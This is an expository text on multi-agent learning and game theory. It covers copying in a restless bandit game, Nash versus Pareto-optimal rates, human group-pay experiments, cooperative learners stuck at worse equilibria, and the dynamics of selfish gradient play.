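The game grew out of an older puzzle. In 1988 Alan Rogers modelled a population in which some individuals learn about a changing environment individually and others copy them with less effort. Copying did not raise the population's average fitness. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) explain why in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. As long as copiers do better than individual learners, more individuals become copiers. But copiers depend on others for fresh information, so their advantage shrinks as they multiply, and the process stops only when both groups do equally well. In the paper's simulations of 1,000 agents, average fitness settles at 0.58 with or without copying. It stays there when the agents can also copy an AI system that has learned from the whole population.

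The bandit game has the same problem if each player must either always copy or never copy. With the values from the experiment described below (N = 3, q_I = 0.1, q_O = 0.8 and q_C = 0.2), a is about 0.214. A player who never copies gets q_I/(a + q_I) = 0.318, whatever the others do. If one of the three always copies, that player gets 0.381. If two always copy, each copier gets only 0.251, because they both depend on a single searcher.

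The paradox disappears when players can choose any copying rate. Every player can still secure 0.318 by never copying, so a player whose unique best choice is to copy some of the time must get more than that. Nakayama and colleagues proved in 2017 that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which all players copy at the same rate, and that players get more there than from individual learning if that rate is above zero.

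### Why selfish players copy too much

The Nash equilibrium still falls short of the best the group can do. The authors define the Pareto-optimal point as the maximum of the total

I(r₁, …, r_N) = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N,

which is total welfare W in another notation. They show that this maximum is also unique and has all players copying at the same rate.

Both rates are zero if N(q_O − q_I) ≤ a + q_O, that is, if the group is too small or copying has too little advantage over search. With the other values above, this happens once q_I reaches about 0.46. Otherwise, let

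X = √[(N − 1)(a + q_O)(q_O − q_I)] and Y = √[N·q_O(a + N·q_I)].

The best common rate for the group is

r_Pareto = [(a + N·q_I)X − (a + q_I)Y] / [N·q_I·X + (q_O − q_I)Y].

The Nash rate is

r_Nash = 1 − 2(a + q_O)² / (B + C + √D),

with B = (q_O − N·q_I)(a + q_O), C = (q_O − q_I)(q_O + N·a) and D = (B − C)² + 4X²Y²/N.

In the three-player game, X is 1.192 and Y is 1.111, which gives r_Pareto = 0.232. B, C and D are 0.507, 1.010 and 2.590, which gives r_Nash = 0.342. The table also includes a 30-player group with the same success and change probabilities.

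| Players | Profile | Copying rate | Payoff per player | Time when nobody knows the good arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No copying | 0 | 0.318 | 42% |
| 3 | Nash | 0.34 | 0.356 | 52% |
| 3 | Pareto | 0.23 | 0.363 | 48% |
| 30 | No copying | 0 | 0.332 | 6% |
| 30 | Nash | 0.89 | 0.487 | 38% |
| 30 | Pareto | 0.60 | 0.625 | 14% |

At the three-player Nash equilibrium, a small increase in a player's copying has no first-order effect on its own payoff but lowers each of the other two payoffs at a rate of 0.062. The slope of I is therefore −0.125, and the total would rise if any player copied slightly less. At the Pareto profile, copying more raises a player's own payoff at a rate of 0.084 and lowers the others' combined payoff at the same rate. A cooperative player therefore has no reason to change how much it copies, although a selfish player would copy more.

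If one player switches to selfish play at the Pareto profile, its best reply is to copy at a rate of 0.41. This raises its payoff from 0.363 to 0.370 but lowers the other two players' payoffs to 0.355 each, so the total falls from 1.089 to 1.079. If all three players reason this way, each ends up with 0.356, less than the 0.363 they started with.

With three players, the Pareto payoff is only 2% above the Nash payoff. With 30 players, it is 28% above, because each player bears a much smaller share of the harm from its own copying and the selfish rate climbs to 0.89.

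The maximum of I is one of many Pareto-optimal profiles. In the three-player game, raising player 1's weight in the total by 10% moves the peak to a profile where player 1 copies at a rate of about 0.255 and the others at about 0.221. Because total fitness falls in every direction from its peak, a small change in weights has a small effect on who gains, unlike in the shared-resource game.

### Does the plain climb get there?

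If the players follow cooperative gradient dynamics, each changes its copying rate rₙ at the rate ∂I/∂rₙ. In the three-player game, the Hessian of I at the Pareto profile has eigenvalues of about −0.37 (twice) and −1.26, so the profile is asymptotically stable. A small shared drift towards more copying decays like e^(−1.26t), while a small gap that opens when one player copies more and another correspondingly less decays more slowly, like e^(−0.37t).

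The main text of the 2020 paper calls this Hessian positive definite, which would make the profile a minimum that the players leave. This is a slip. The appendix derives the eigenvalues for any number of players and shows that they are all negative, as a maximum requires. (The matrix there is half the Hessian, so its eigenvalues need doubling.)

The earlier result that only corners can be asymptotically stable under mixed strategies does not apply here. Although rₙ is a probability, the player uses it repeatedly in a process with memory, so the long-run payoff is a nonlinear function of it.

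Nakayama and colleagues find two faults in plain gradient ascent. The first is that it may leave the cube of allowed copying rates. For example, if player 1 never copies and the other two always do, the slope of I in r₁ is about −0.56. The group needs more search than player 1 can provide, so the unconstrained rule would give player 1 a negative copying rate. Projection holds r₁ at zero instead. The other two players then copy less, and once their rates fall to about 0.55, the slope in r₁ turns positive and player 1 starts to copy too.

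Their second objection is that they could not easily tell whether the Pareto profile attracts every path. They note that I has saddle points outside the cube, which could matter to a path that wanders out. With projection, however, the first-order conditions in their own appendix seem to settle the question, although the authors use them only to locate the maximum. The appendix shows that ∂I/∂rₙ is a positive number times

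A/(a + qₙ)² − K,

where qₙ is player n's value of q, A = (q_O − q_I)κ − q_I(a + q_O), and K is the sum of q_I·q_O·r_k/[(a + q_k)(a + κ)] over all players k. At any given profile, A and K are the same for everyone, and K is positive as soon as anybody copies.

At a fixed point of the projected climb, a player with a rate below 1 can't have a positive slope, and a player with a rate above 0 can't have a negative one. We assume that N(q_O − q_I) > a + q_O, so that some copying is worthwhile.

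A must be positive at any fixed point. If A were zero or negative, every slope would be negative whenever anyone copied, so the players could only stop where nobody copies. But when nobody copies, κ = N·q_I, which makes A positive.

With A positive, the expression above is smaller for players who copy more, because they have a larger qₙ. Suppose two players stopped at different rates. The one who copies less has a rate below 1, so its slope is at most zero. The one who copies more has a rate above 0, so its slope is at least zero. But the player who copies more must have the smaller slope, which is a contradiction, so all players must copy at the same rate.

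This common rate can't be 0, where K is zero and all the slopes are positive, or 1, where κ is zero and A is negative. In between, the condition for a zero slope becomes

A(a + κ) = N·q_I·q_O·r(a + q).

As r rises from zero, the left side falls while A is positive, and the right side grows from zero. They cross exactly once, at r_Pareto.

The cube therefore contains a single fixed point. *Projected Dynamical Systems on Irregular, Non-Euclidean Domains for Nonlinear Optimization* (2018) proves that projected gradient flows on sets of this kind always approach the points that satisfy the first-order conditions. Only one point does so here, so the players should reach the Pareto profile from every start, including the corner where everyone always copies and nobody earns anything. If copying is not worthwhile, the same reasoning shows that the only fixed point is the profile in which nobody copies.

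### A best response for the group

Instead of repairing the gradient climb, Nakayama and colleagues replaced it. Their starting point is the best response dynamics, in which each player moves steadily towards the strategy that would be best for it if the others stayed put:

drₙ/dt = β(r̄ₙ) − rₙ,

where r̄ₙ is the average copying rate of the others and β gives the best reply. The target is always between 0 and 1, so the players never leave the cube.

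A cooperative version would use the reply that maximises I, but the authors found the resulting function too complicated. They chose a simpler target, β_P(r̄), which is the value of r that solves

∂w/∂r + ∂w/∂r̄ = 0,

with both slopes taken at (r, r̄). If there are two solutions the player uses the larger, and it replaces any value outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearer limit. The sum of the two slopes measures how a player's own payoff would change if everyone, itself included, copied slightly more. So the player looks for the rate at which it would no longer want everybody to shift together. When all players copy at the same rate, this is the condition for the best common rate, and r_Pareto is the only fixed point.

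When players copy at different rates, β_P can be far from the group's true best reply. If the other two players in the worked game never copy, player 1's copying does them no harm, and both its own payoff and the total are highest when it copies at a rate of 0.56. But β_P gives a rate of only 0.32, because the rule is calculated as if the others suffered from copying as player 1 does. A player who starts at 0.5 would lower its rate even though I rises with r₁ there. The squared-gradient argument does not apply to this rule, so convergence needs a separate proof.

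The authors give one using a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that keeps shrinking along every path. Let xₙ = rₙ − r_Pareto be player n's error and S the sum of all the errors. Their function is

V = ½(x₁² + … + x_N²) + ½S².

It is zero at the Pareto profile and positive everywhere else. The proof also needs a bound on how strongly a player reacts to the others. From the shape of β_P, the authors obtain

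β_P(r̄ₙ) − r_Pareto = −γₙ(S − xₙ), with 0 ≤ γₙ ≤ c < 1.

If the others copy too much in total, player n's target is too low, but by less than their total error. Player n's own error therefore changes at the rate

dxₙ/dt = −γₙS − (1 − γₙ)xₙ.

Substituting this into the derivative of V makes the mixed terms combine neatly and leaves

dV/dt = −Σ(1 − γₙ)xₙ² − (1 + Σγₙ)S² ≤ −2(1 − c)V.

So V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(1−c)t) from any starting point. In the three-player game, c is 1/4, which gives e^(−1.5t). According to the paper, the version with discrete steps also converges if the steps are small enough.

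The same function V also works for selfish players if it is measured from the Nash equilibrium. With the selfish best reply in place of β_P, the γₙ are at most 1/2, and V falls at least as fast as e^(−t). For players who follow the slope of their own payoff, slightly modified to keep them in the cube, the paper proves convergence only from starts near the equilibrium. It supports the general claim with computed paths for two players and a check of 1,000 random profiles for ten players, where V appeared to be falling throughout.

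The paper suggests that a Pareto-type best response could be useful in games generally. It works in the restless bandit game partly because the players are interchangeable and the group does best when they all act alike. In the prisoner's dilemma with temptation 7, by contrast, the total is highest if only one player cooperates. Each player who applies the rule there solves 5 − 3p − 3q = 0 for its own probability of cooperating. If player 1 always cooperates, player 2's target is 2/3, so two players who start at the best profile move to (1, 2/3). Their total falls to 6.33, whereas plain cooperative gradient ascent would have kept it at 7.

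### People paid by the group total

In 2017 Nakayama and colleagues ran the three-player game with 33 people in 11 groups at two Japanese universities. The members of each group knew each other, and the group earned 3 yen for every coin any member collected, so they all had a reason to maximise the total. Each group played three thirty-minute rounds, and the average player took between 263 and 322 actions per round. Players could not talk during play, but in the two ten-minute breaks they could discuss how to get more coins.

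| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median copying rate | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Mean copying rate | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Estimated typical rate (95% credible interval) | 0.34 (0.28–0.41) | 0.24 (0.17–0.30) | 0.26 (0.20–0.31) |
| Mean payoff | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

People started near the Nash rate of 0.34 and then moved to about the Pareto rate of 0.23. The estimates in the third row come from a statistical model that allows for differences between groups, and their intervals exclude the Nash rate in the last two rounds. The mean copying rates fell less than the medians, which suggests that a few people kept copying heavily. The statistical model gives little weight to such outliers, but a group's total depends on how much each member copies.

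Payoffs did not improve as the theory predicts. They rose slightly in round 2, then fell in round 3 to below where they had started. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, since moving from the Nash rate to the Pareto rate should raise the mean payoff by only 0.007, less than the standard error of 0.01 in each round. But without a clear improvement, people are unlikely to have found the Pareto rate by noticing that their total had gone up. It seems more likely that they worked out a plan together, which they had two opportunities to do. The button for copying was labelled "Cheat!", which may also have helped.

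The high payoffs are more puzzling. No profile of fixed copying rates in the model gives an average above 0.363, yet people averaged 0.40 and 0.42 in the first two rounds. They may have timed their copying. When the good arm changes, everyone loses it at once, so a player who has just lost it can infer that nobody has anything worth copying yet. Searching first and copying later would then beat any fixed rate. Unlike in the model, a good arm in the laboratory game paid one, two or three coins, and players could leave one that paid little to look for a better one. The rate of 0.23 is therefore the optimum for a somewhat different game from the one people played.

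The experiment also had no groups whose members earned only their own coins. People might have copied less in later rounds under any payment scheme, because they had learned the game. The authors list a noncooperative version as future work.

Other experiments have compared group and individual incentives in different tasks. In *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024) had 160 people search for coins in a virtual courtyard in groups of four. They paid half of the groups by group success and half by individual success. When the coins lay in a few rich patches, individuals who often joined other people's finds collected more, but groups collected more if fewer members crowded onto the same patch. The bandit model describes the same conflict of interest. Toyokawa, Kim and Kameda (2014), in *Human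 Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas*, use the term "information scroungers" for people who take too much advantage of what others find.

Group pay reduced this behaviour, though the strength of the evidence depends on the measure. In the environment with rich patches, the share of observed finds that people joined was 0.06 lower under group pay, with a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.16. A model used to infer from people's movements when they decided to approach a successful player gave clearer evidence of a reduction. People also collected about 15 more coins each under group pay when they faced the rich patches for a second round in a row, but there was no clear difference in the first round. Unlike in the bandit game, people who joined a patch in Deffner and colleagues' task took coins that its finder could have collected. The results support the prediction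 that group pay reduces copying, but they can't confirm any particular rate.

Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, found a similar effect without any competition for coins. They asked 141 people in 23 groups to mark places on a map of London, sometimes showed them the group's average answer, and let them answer again. When the reward depended on individual accuracy, people who saw the average moved towards it, and the group's combined answer got worse. When the reward depended on the group's accuracy, seeing the average changed neither the spread of answers nor the group's error. But the evidence that the spread differed overall between the two kinds of reward was weak.

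A bandit experiment that compared both kinds of pay would also detect a difference more easily with larger groups. With 30 players, the predicted gap in payoffs is about twenty times as wide as it was for the three-player groups.

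## Why can fully cooperative players still settle on a worse outcome?

In the restless bandit game, total welfare W has a single peak, so the players reach it from any starting profile. In many other games W has several peaks, and the starting profile determines which one the players reach. A lower peak can be asymptotically stable even when every player would be better off at a higher one.

### A game with two ways to match

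Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both always receive the same payoff.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0 | 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose A. Each player's expected payoff is

u = 3pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 4pq,

and W = 2u. The slopes of W are 8q − 2 for player 1 and 8p − 2 for player 2. Both are zero at (1/4, 1/4), where each player gets only 0.75. Adding and subtracting the two equations of motion gives

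d(p + q)/dt = 8(p + q − 1/2) and d(p − q)/dt = −8(p − q).

The gap between p and q closes, while their sum moves away from 1/2. The fixed point is therefore a saddle, reached only from starting points where p + q is exactly 1/2. If the sum starts above 1/2, both players end up always choosing A and get 3 each, but if it starts below 1/2, they end up always choosing B and get 1 each. The starting points that lead to B form a triangle with two sides of length 1/2, which covers 1/8 of the square.

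At the B corner both slopes are −2, so the players return to it after any disturbance that leaves p + q below 1/2. Both prefer the A corner, but no small move takes them there.

The same steps work for any payoffs a and b with a ≥ b > 0. The slope of u in p is (a + b)q − b, the saddle lies at b/(a + b) for both players, and the area of the bad basin is

½ · [2b/(a + b)]² = 2b²/(a + b)².

The bad basin covers half of the square if the payoffs are equal, and it shrinks as a grows. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 2 and 1 to show that cooperative learners can get stuck. With these payoffs, the bad basin covers 2/9 of the square.

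Now suppose each mismatch gives both players a payoff of −10. Adding 10 to every payoff changes no slope, so the players move as they would in a game with payoffs of 13 and 11 for matching and 0 otherwise. The basin of the worse outcome then covers 2 · 11²/24², or about 42%, of the square. As the penalty rises, this share approaches one half, because the difference between 3 and 1 becomes small relative to the penalty.

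Adding players has a similar effect. Suppose ten players get 3 each if all choose A, 1 each if all choose B, and nothing otherwise. If they all start with the same probability of choosing A, they end at B when that probability is below 0.47. With two players, the threshold is 0.25.

### The trouble with independent choices

In a common-interest game, selfish and cooperative players take the same path at different speeds, so selfishness is not the cause of settling on a worse outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty in such games as equilibrium selection, since everyone agrees on the best outcome but separate learners still have to arrive at the same equilibrium.

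Cooperative players can get stuck at a worse outcome because they randomize independently. Suppose both always choose B, and then each starts choosing A 1% of the time. They mismatch in almost 2% of rounds and both choose A in only 0.01%, so the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.9804. If they could use a shared random signal to choose A in the same 1% of rounds, the average would rise to 1.02. Zhang, Shi and colleagues make the same point by letting a single controller choose the probabilities of all four combinations of actions. The average payoff is then linear in those probabilities, so it has no inferior local peaks.

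Central control doesn't help if the controller must still give each player an independent policy. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues prove in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that a central learner under this restriction makes exactly the same gradient updates as separate learners that all update at the same time. Each player's action probabilities depend only on its own parameters, so each player can use the shared reward to compute its own part of the joint gradient.

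*Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023), which also discusses the 3-and-1 game, looks for a sense in which the better equilibrium is more stable. If the players switch from B to A one after the other, the first loses 1 and the second gains 3, for a total gain of 2. Switching from A to B brings a total loss of 2. By this measure, only the A corner is globally stable. But both corners are locally stable, and players who follow gradients respond only to local incentives.

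Cooperation does change the result when the players' payoffs differ. In one of Milchtaich's stag hunts, a player who chooses A always gets 0, while a player who chooses B gets 1 if the other also chooses B and −3 otherwise. Selfish players face the same slopes as in the 3-and-1 game, so 7/8 of starts lead to A, which is now the worse outcome. Cooperative players also take each other's losses into account, so for them W = 2 − 5p − 5q + 8pq, and the share of starts that lead to A falls to 9/32, or 28%.

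### When a safe action attracts everyone

In the two-action game, players who start by choosing at random, with p = q = 1/2, always reach the better outcome, but with a third action they can settle on a worse one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 0 | −10 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | −10 | 0 | 3 |

Against a partner who chooses each action a third of the time, A and C earn −7/3 on average and B earns 1/3. Both players therefore shift towards B, which increases B's advantage, and they settle at a payoff of 1. With a penalty below 2, A and C would have earned more than B at the start.

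Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. A player judges an action by its average result against partners who are still learning, which favours actions that are safe whatever the partner does over actions that work well only if the partner makes a particular choice.

The problem is common in the games researchers use as tests. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) reports that in most of the cooperative games it considers, the expected gradient initially points away from the optimum, because the players are unlikely to all cooperate by chance. The paper studies errors from limited samples, so it changes the rewards to remove this separate problem. It cuts the penalty for a failed attempt at cooperation from 0.1 to 0.015 in Level-Based Foraging and to 0.02 in BoulderPush, two simulated tasks. Players who face real losses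 from a mismatch can't do this, because they don't control the rewards.

### Local peaks and Nash equilibria

Both corners of the 3-and-1 game are Nash equilibria as well as local peaks. Peshkin and colleagues ask whether the two always coincide when all players receive the same payoff.

Gradient ascent can trap cooperative players at a profile that is not a Nash equilibrium. In a one-shot game with mixed strategies, a player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so if no small change to them helps, no large one does either. This can fail if a player uses the same probability more than once. Suppose a player acts twice, cannot tell the two occasions apart, and gets 3 for choosing A both times, 1 for choosing B both times and 0 otherwise. If it chooses A with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p² + (1 − p)². This has a local peak of 1 at p = 0, although the player could get 3 by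 jumping to p = 1 without any other player changing strategy. Peshkin and colleagues prove their general result with a similar construction, in which one player's payoff curve has two peaks of different heights.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues give another example, in which a player cannot see a changing state and the slope of its payoff is zero at p = 1/2. The player gets 2/3 there but could get 10/13 at p = 1/4. However, p = 1/2 is the lowest point of that payoff curve, so a player using gradient ascent would move away from it after the slightest disturbance.

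Conversely, Peshkin and colleagues state that every strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse, is a local optimum. This is true at the corners of a mixed-strategy game when every slope of the payoff there is nonzero. Their proof for interior points considers only one player's changes at a time, so it can miss gains from players changing together. For example, if one player chooses x, the other chooses y, and both receive −x² − y² + 3xy, then (0, 0) is a strict Nash equilibrium but not a local optimum, because the payoff rises when x and y increase together.

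Peshkin and colleagues also test a game in which the first player can either take a safe 5 or enter a coordination game that pays 10 for matching and −10 for mismatching. If the second player acts fairly randomly, the first player does best to take the 5, and the second then has no reason to become more predictable. The learners typically headed towards this outcome at first, but in all ten runs they eventually reached a payoff close to 10. The formula used for the probabilities never lets them reach zero, so the first player still entered the coordination game occasionally, and the second kept a slight incentive to commit to one action. The same formula would not help in the 3-and-1 game, because the remaining chance of choosing A pushes both players back towards B.

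### How bad is the average outcome?

The worst stable outcome says little about how players usually do, because its basin may be small. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, study this for a family of learning rules in potential games, which include all common-interest games. Under these Q-replicator dynamics, the probability x that a player gives to an action changes at the rate

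x^q · (the action's payoff − an average payoff over all the player's actions, weighted by x^q).

This is gradient ascent when q = 0 and the replicator equation from evolutionary biology when q = 1. Under the replicator equation, rare actions spread slowly even if they do well.

Sakos and colleagues prove that each of these rules converges to a single Nash equilibrium whenever every action starts with positive probability, and that only finitely many equilibria can be limits. The theorem assumes that every Nash equilibrium is regular, both in the game and in every smaller game made by deleting actions. At a regular equilibrium, each player uses all of its best replies with positive probability, and the Hessian of the potential over the actions in use has no zero eigenvalue. Almost all finite potential games meet this condition, but a game in which every outcome has the same payoff does not.

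To measure performance, they divide the highest possible total by the average total over random starts, so a value of 1 means that almost every start succeeds. They call this ratio the average price of anarchy. In the 3-and-1 game, the average payoff over starts spread evenly across the square is 7/8 · 3 + 1/8 · 1 = 2.75, so the ratio is 1.09. For general payoffs a and b, with no mismatch penalty, the average is

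a − (a − b) · 2b²/(a + b)².

This never falls below about 89% of a, a minimum it reaches when a is about 1.78 times b. If b is much smaller than a, players lose more by settling on the bad outcome, but its basin is tiny. The usual price of anarchy, which compares the best outcome with the worst equilibrium, is a/b here and has no upper limit.

The main bound covers symmetric potential games with two players and two actions each, where the highest-payoff equilibrium is also risk-dominant, meaning that its action is the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. In these games, the average price of anarchy of gradient ascent is at most 2, and some games come arbitrarily close to 2. Gradient ascent also does at least as well on average as the replicator equation in these games, but the replicator equation does better when the highest-payoff equilibrium is not risk-dominant.

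Sakos and colleagues also simulated larger games in which two players get a positive payoff only if their actions match. For each number of actions, they drew 100 random games and ran both rules from 1,000 starting points.

| Actions per player | Gradient ascent: mean ratio | Gradient ascent: worst game | Replicator: mean ratio | Replicator: worst game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
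| 5 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.28 |

Gradient ascent achieved about 88% to 90% of the best total on average, and the number of actions made little difference. But mismatches carried no penalty in these games, and the best match was also the least risky, both of which favour gradient ascent. With a mismatch penalty of 10, the average in the 3-and-1 game drops to 2.16, or 72% of the maximum. Assuming random starts may also be too generous, because a group that already has a convention of choosing B starts deep inside the region that leads to the worse outcome and will stay there.

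### Restarts, noise and shared signals

The simplest remedy is to restart from another random point. In the 3-and-1 game, three starts all fail with probability 1/512. Even with the penalty of 10, five starts all fail only about 1.3% of the time. The players must agree to restart together, though, and remember the best outcome so they can return to it. Restarting a large group also discards its partial successes. If twenty separate pairs play the 3-and-1 game, all of them succeed from a random start only 7% of the time, so restarting everyone until no pair fails takes about 14 attempts on average. Restarting only the pairs that failed would be much quicker.

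Noise can get players out of a bad outcome without a full restart. In log-linear learning, one player at a time picks a new action, with probabilities proportional to e^(β × payoff), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) notes that this is the only learning rule it reviews that is known to reach the equilibrium with the highest potential, which in common-interest games is the best outcome for everyone. The paper's bounds on the time needed grow polynomially in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall, while an earlier bound for a special class of potential games grew exponentially.

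The right amount of noise depends on the penalty. With no penalty and β = 2, a player at the B corner tries A in 12% of its revisions, and in the long run both players choose A about 98% of the time. With a penalty of 10 and the same β, a player at B would try A about once in 3.6 billion revisions. Adding noise by lowering β to 0.5 raises this to about once in 250 revisions, but the players then spend only 73% of their time at the better outcome, where both choose A.

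Players lose less by exploring if they explore together. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) links agents so that each one's choice can depend on the choices of others. One of its test tasks requires exactly K of N agents to choose a particular action. Independent agents do best by each choosing it with probability K/N, but when K is five and N is ten, they succeed only 25% of the time. When the paper adds a penalty for failed coordination, the independent methods settle on poor outcomes, while the linked policies remain reliable. Removing the links makes performance collapse, so the players need to coordinate while they act as well as while they learn.

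### Changing what the players climb

Players can also judge actions by how well they might turn out. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps estimates that track the highest returns seen for each action, and uses them to try promising combinations more often. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build optimism into the objective itself. In a one-shot game, their players climb

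(1/β) · log(average of e^(βu)),

which gives extra weight to high payoffs. In the 3-and-1 game with β = 1, this amounts to replacing the payoffs 3, 1 and 0 by e³, e and 1. The bad basin shrinks from 12.5% of the square to 1.4%, or from 42% to 2.8% with the mismatch penalty of 10. Once both players always choose the same action, the objective equals the ordinary payoff, so in this game optimism doesn't distort the value of the final outcome.

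In one experiment on a small grid, ordinary learners mostly stayed at a safe but inferior position, while optimistic learners found the best one despite a penalty of 10 for near misses. Optimism helped less in a task where two players balance a ball on a table. Over ten runs, optimistic learners scored 169.2 on average (standard deviation 1.6) and ordinary learners 167.1 (standard deviation 4.1).

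Optimism can lead players to favour the worse outcome when payoffs are random. Suppose matching on A always pays 3, while matching on B pays 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so that B's average is still 1. The average of e^u is then about 20 for A and 2,200 for B, so optimistic players with β = 1 favour B.

Each player can also consider how its move will affect what the others learn next. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) apply this to a stag hunt in which each player follows the gradient of its own payoff. The share of starting points that led to cooperation rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. Accounting for the others' learning also shifts the fixed points slightly, so they recommend phasing it out once the players are in the right basin. In the 3-and-1 game, however, looking one step ahead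 doesn't change the share of starting points that lead to B, which stays at exactly 1/8. Players move away from the line p + q = 1/2 faster, but those below it still move towards B.

Regularisation removes the extra peaks by adding a term to the objective. Zhang, Shi and colleagues reward each player for the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. They prove that learning then approaches the best value of the modified objective, up to estimation errors, provided that the entropy term is strong enough and every action keeps some minimum probability. In the 3-and-1 game, the objective becomes concave only if the term has a weight of at least 1. At that weight, players from every start end up choosing A about 94% of the time and get 2.66 each, slightly less than the 2.75 that plain gradient ascent averages over random starts. With the mismatch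 penalty of 10, the required weight is 6 and the players choose A only 79% of the time. They mismatch so often that their average payoff is −1.39, worse than if they had settled on B.

In both cases the players can then drop the entropy term and climb to a payoff of 3, since they are in the basin that leads there. This doesn't work in the game with the safe action. With a strong entropy term, that game has a single best profile, which must give A and C equal probability, and from any such profile gradient ascent without the term leads to B.

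Other forms of regularisation choose among equally good outcomes. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) adds a strongly concave term, with weight λ, to a concave potential, so that the modified potential has a single maximum. At that maximum, no player can gain more than a small amount in the original game by deviating, and this amount is proportional to λ for a given regularising term. In the shared-resource game with two players, where every split of X = 1/2 maximises W, subtracting 0.1(x₁² + x₂²) selects the equal split. Total use falls from 0.5 to 0.476, and W falls from 0.25 to 0.2494. Because the method assumes a concave potential, it can't remove a separate lower peak like the one in the 3-and-1 game.

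Their algorithm repeatedly maximises a simpler function that lies below the potential and equals it at the current profile. This helps when the payoff has a kink. In one of their examples, two players both receive 5 − |x₁ + x₂| − 0.1(x₁² + x₂²), which is concave and highest at (0, 0). At (4, −4) each gets only 1.8, but neither can gain by moving alone, because |x₁ + x₂| would grow by more than 0.1(x₁² + x₂²) could shrink. Players who take turns choosing their best reply therefore stay there. The algorithm moves both strategies at once and reaches (0, 0), but it needs a coordinator to pass information between the players.

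## Where do players end up when each follows only its own payoff?

Cooperative players always raise total welfare W, even when they stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest. Selfish players each follow the gradient of their own payoff, and each player's move changes the gradients the others face. They may converge to a Nash equilibrium, cycle around one forever, or stop at a profile that isn't an equilibrium.

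### The game Jacobian

The analysis starts with the fixed points, where every player's own slope is zero or pushes against a boundary. The next step is to see what happens after a small disturbance. For players climbing W, the Hessian gives the answer. For selfish players, the game Jacobian takes its place. If each strategy is a single number, the entry in row i and column j is

∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ,

which measures how much player i's own slope changes as player j's strategy rises. A disturbance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ again changes like e^(μt), but μ can now be a complex number. Its real part determines whether the disturbance grows or shrinks, and an imaginary part makes the path turn. A fixed point inside the strategy set is asymptotically stable if all the real parts are negative, and unstable if any is positive. At a corner, nonzero slopes that all point outwards hold the players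 in place, as they do at mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

A stable fixed point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, prove this with a family of two-player games. One member of the family, written with payoffs instead of costs, is

u₁ = −x₁² − 2x₁x₂ and u₂ = ½x₂² + 2x₁x₂.

The own slopes are −2x₁ − 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂, which are both zero only at (0, 0). The Jacobian has rows (−2, −2) and (2, 1), and its eigenvalues are about −0.5 ± 1.3i, so the players spiral in towards (0, 0). Player 2 is at the lowest point of its own payoff curve there, so any move would help it if player 1 stayed put. But when x₂ rises, player 1 lowers x₁, which soon reverses player 2's slope and brings x₂ back down.

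The same fixed point becomes unstable if player 2 adjusts more than twice as fast as player 1, because player 2 then moves away from it before player 1 can react. In cooperative gradient ascent, by contrast, fixed speeds don't change which interior profiles are peaks.

Conversely, a Nash equilibrium can be a saddle that selfish players leave, as in the earlier game where both receive −x² − y² + 3xy. Mazumdar and colleagues extend the result about avoiding strict saddles to selfish players whose choices have no boundaries. From random starts and with small enough steps, these players almost never converge to a strict saddle, even if their step sizes differ. The paper also finds that the Nash equilibrium is a saddle that learners avoid in many randomly drawn linear-quadratic games, which are a standard benchmark for learning agents.

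### Why selfish players can circle

The Hessian of W is symmetric because its entries are second derivatives of a single function, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, so cooperative players can't rotate around a fixed point. In the game Jacobian, the entry in row 1, column 2 comes from u₁, while the entry in row 2, column 1 comes from u₂. These entries can differ, which makes complex eigenvalues possible.

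Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, give a minimal example. With payoffs u₁ = −xy and u₂ = xy, the selfish rule is

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the players circle the origin forever. With finite steps, they drift outwards. A step size of 0.1 multiplies the distance by √1.01 at each step, so the distance doubles after about 140 steps. Cooperative players would not move, because W is zero everywhere.

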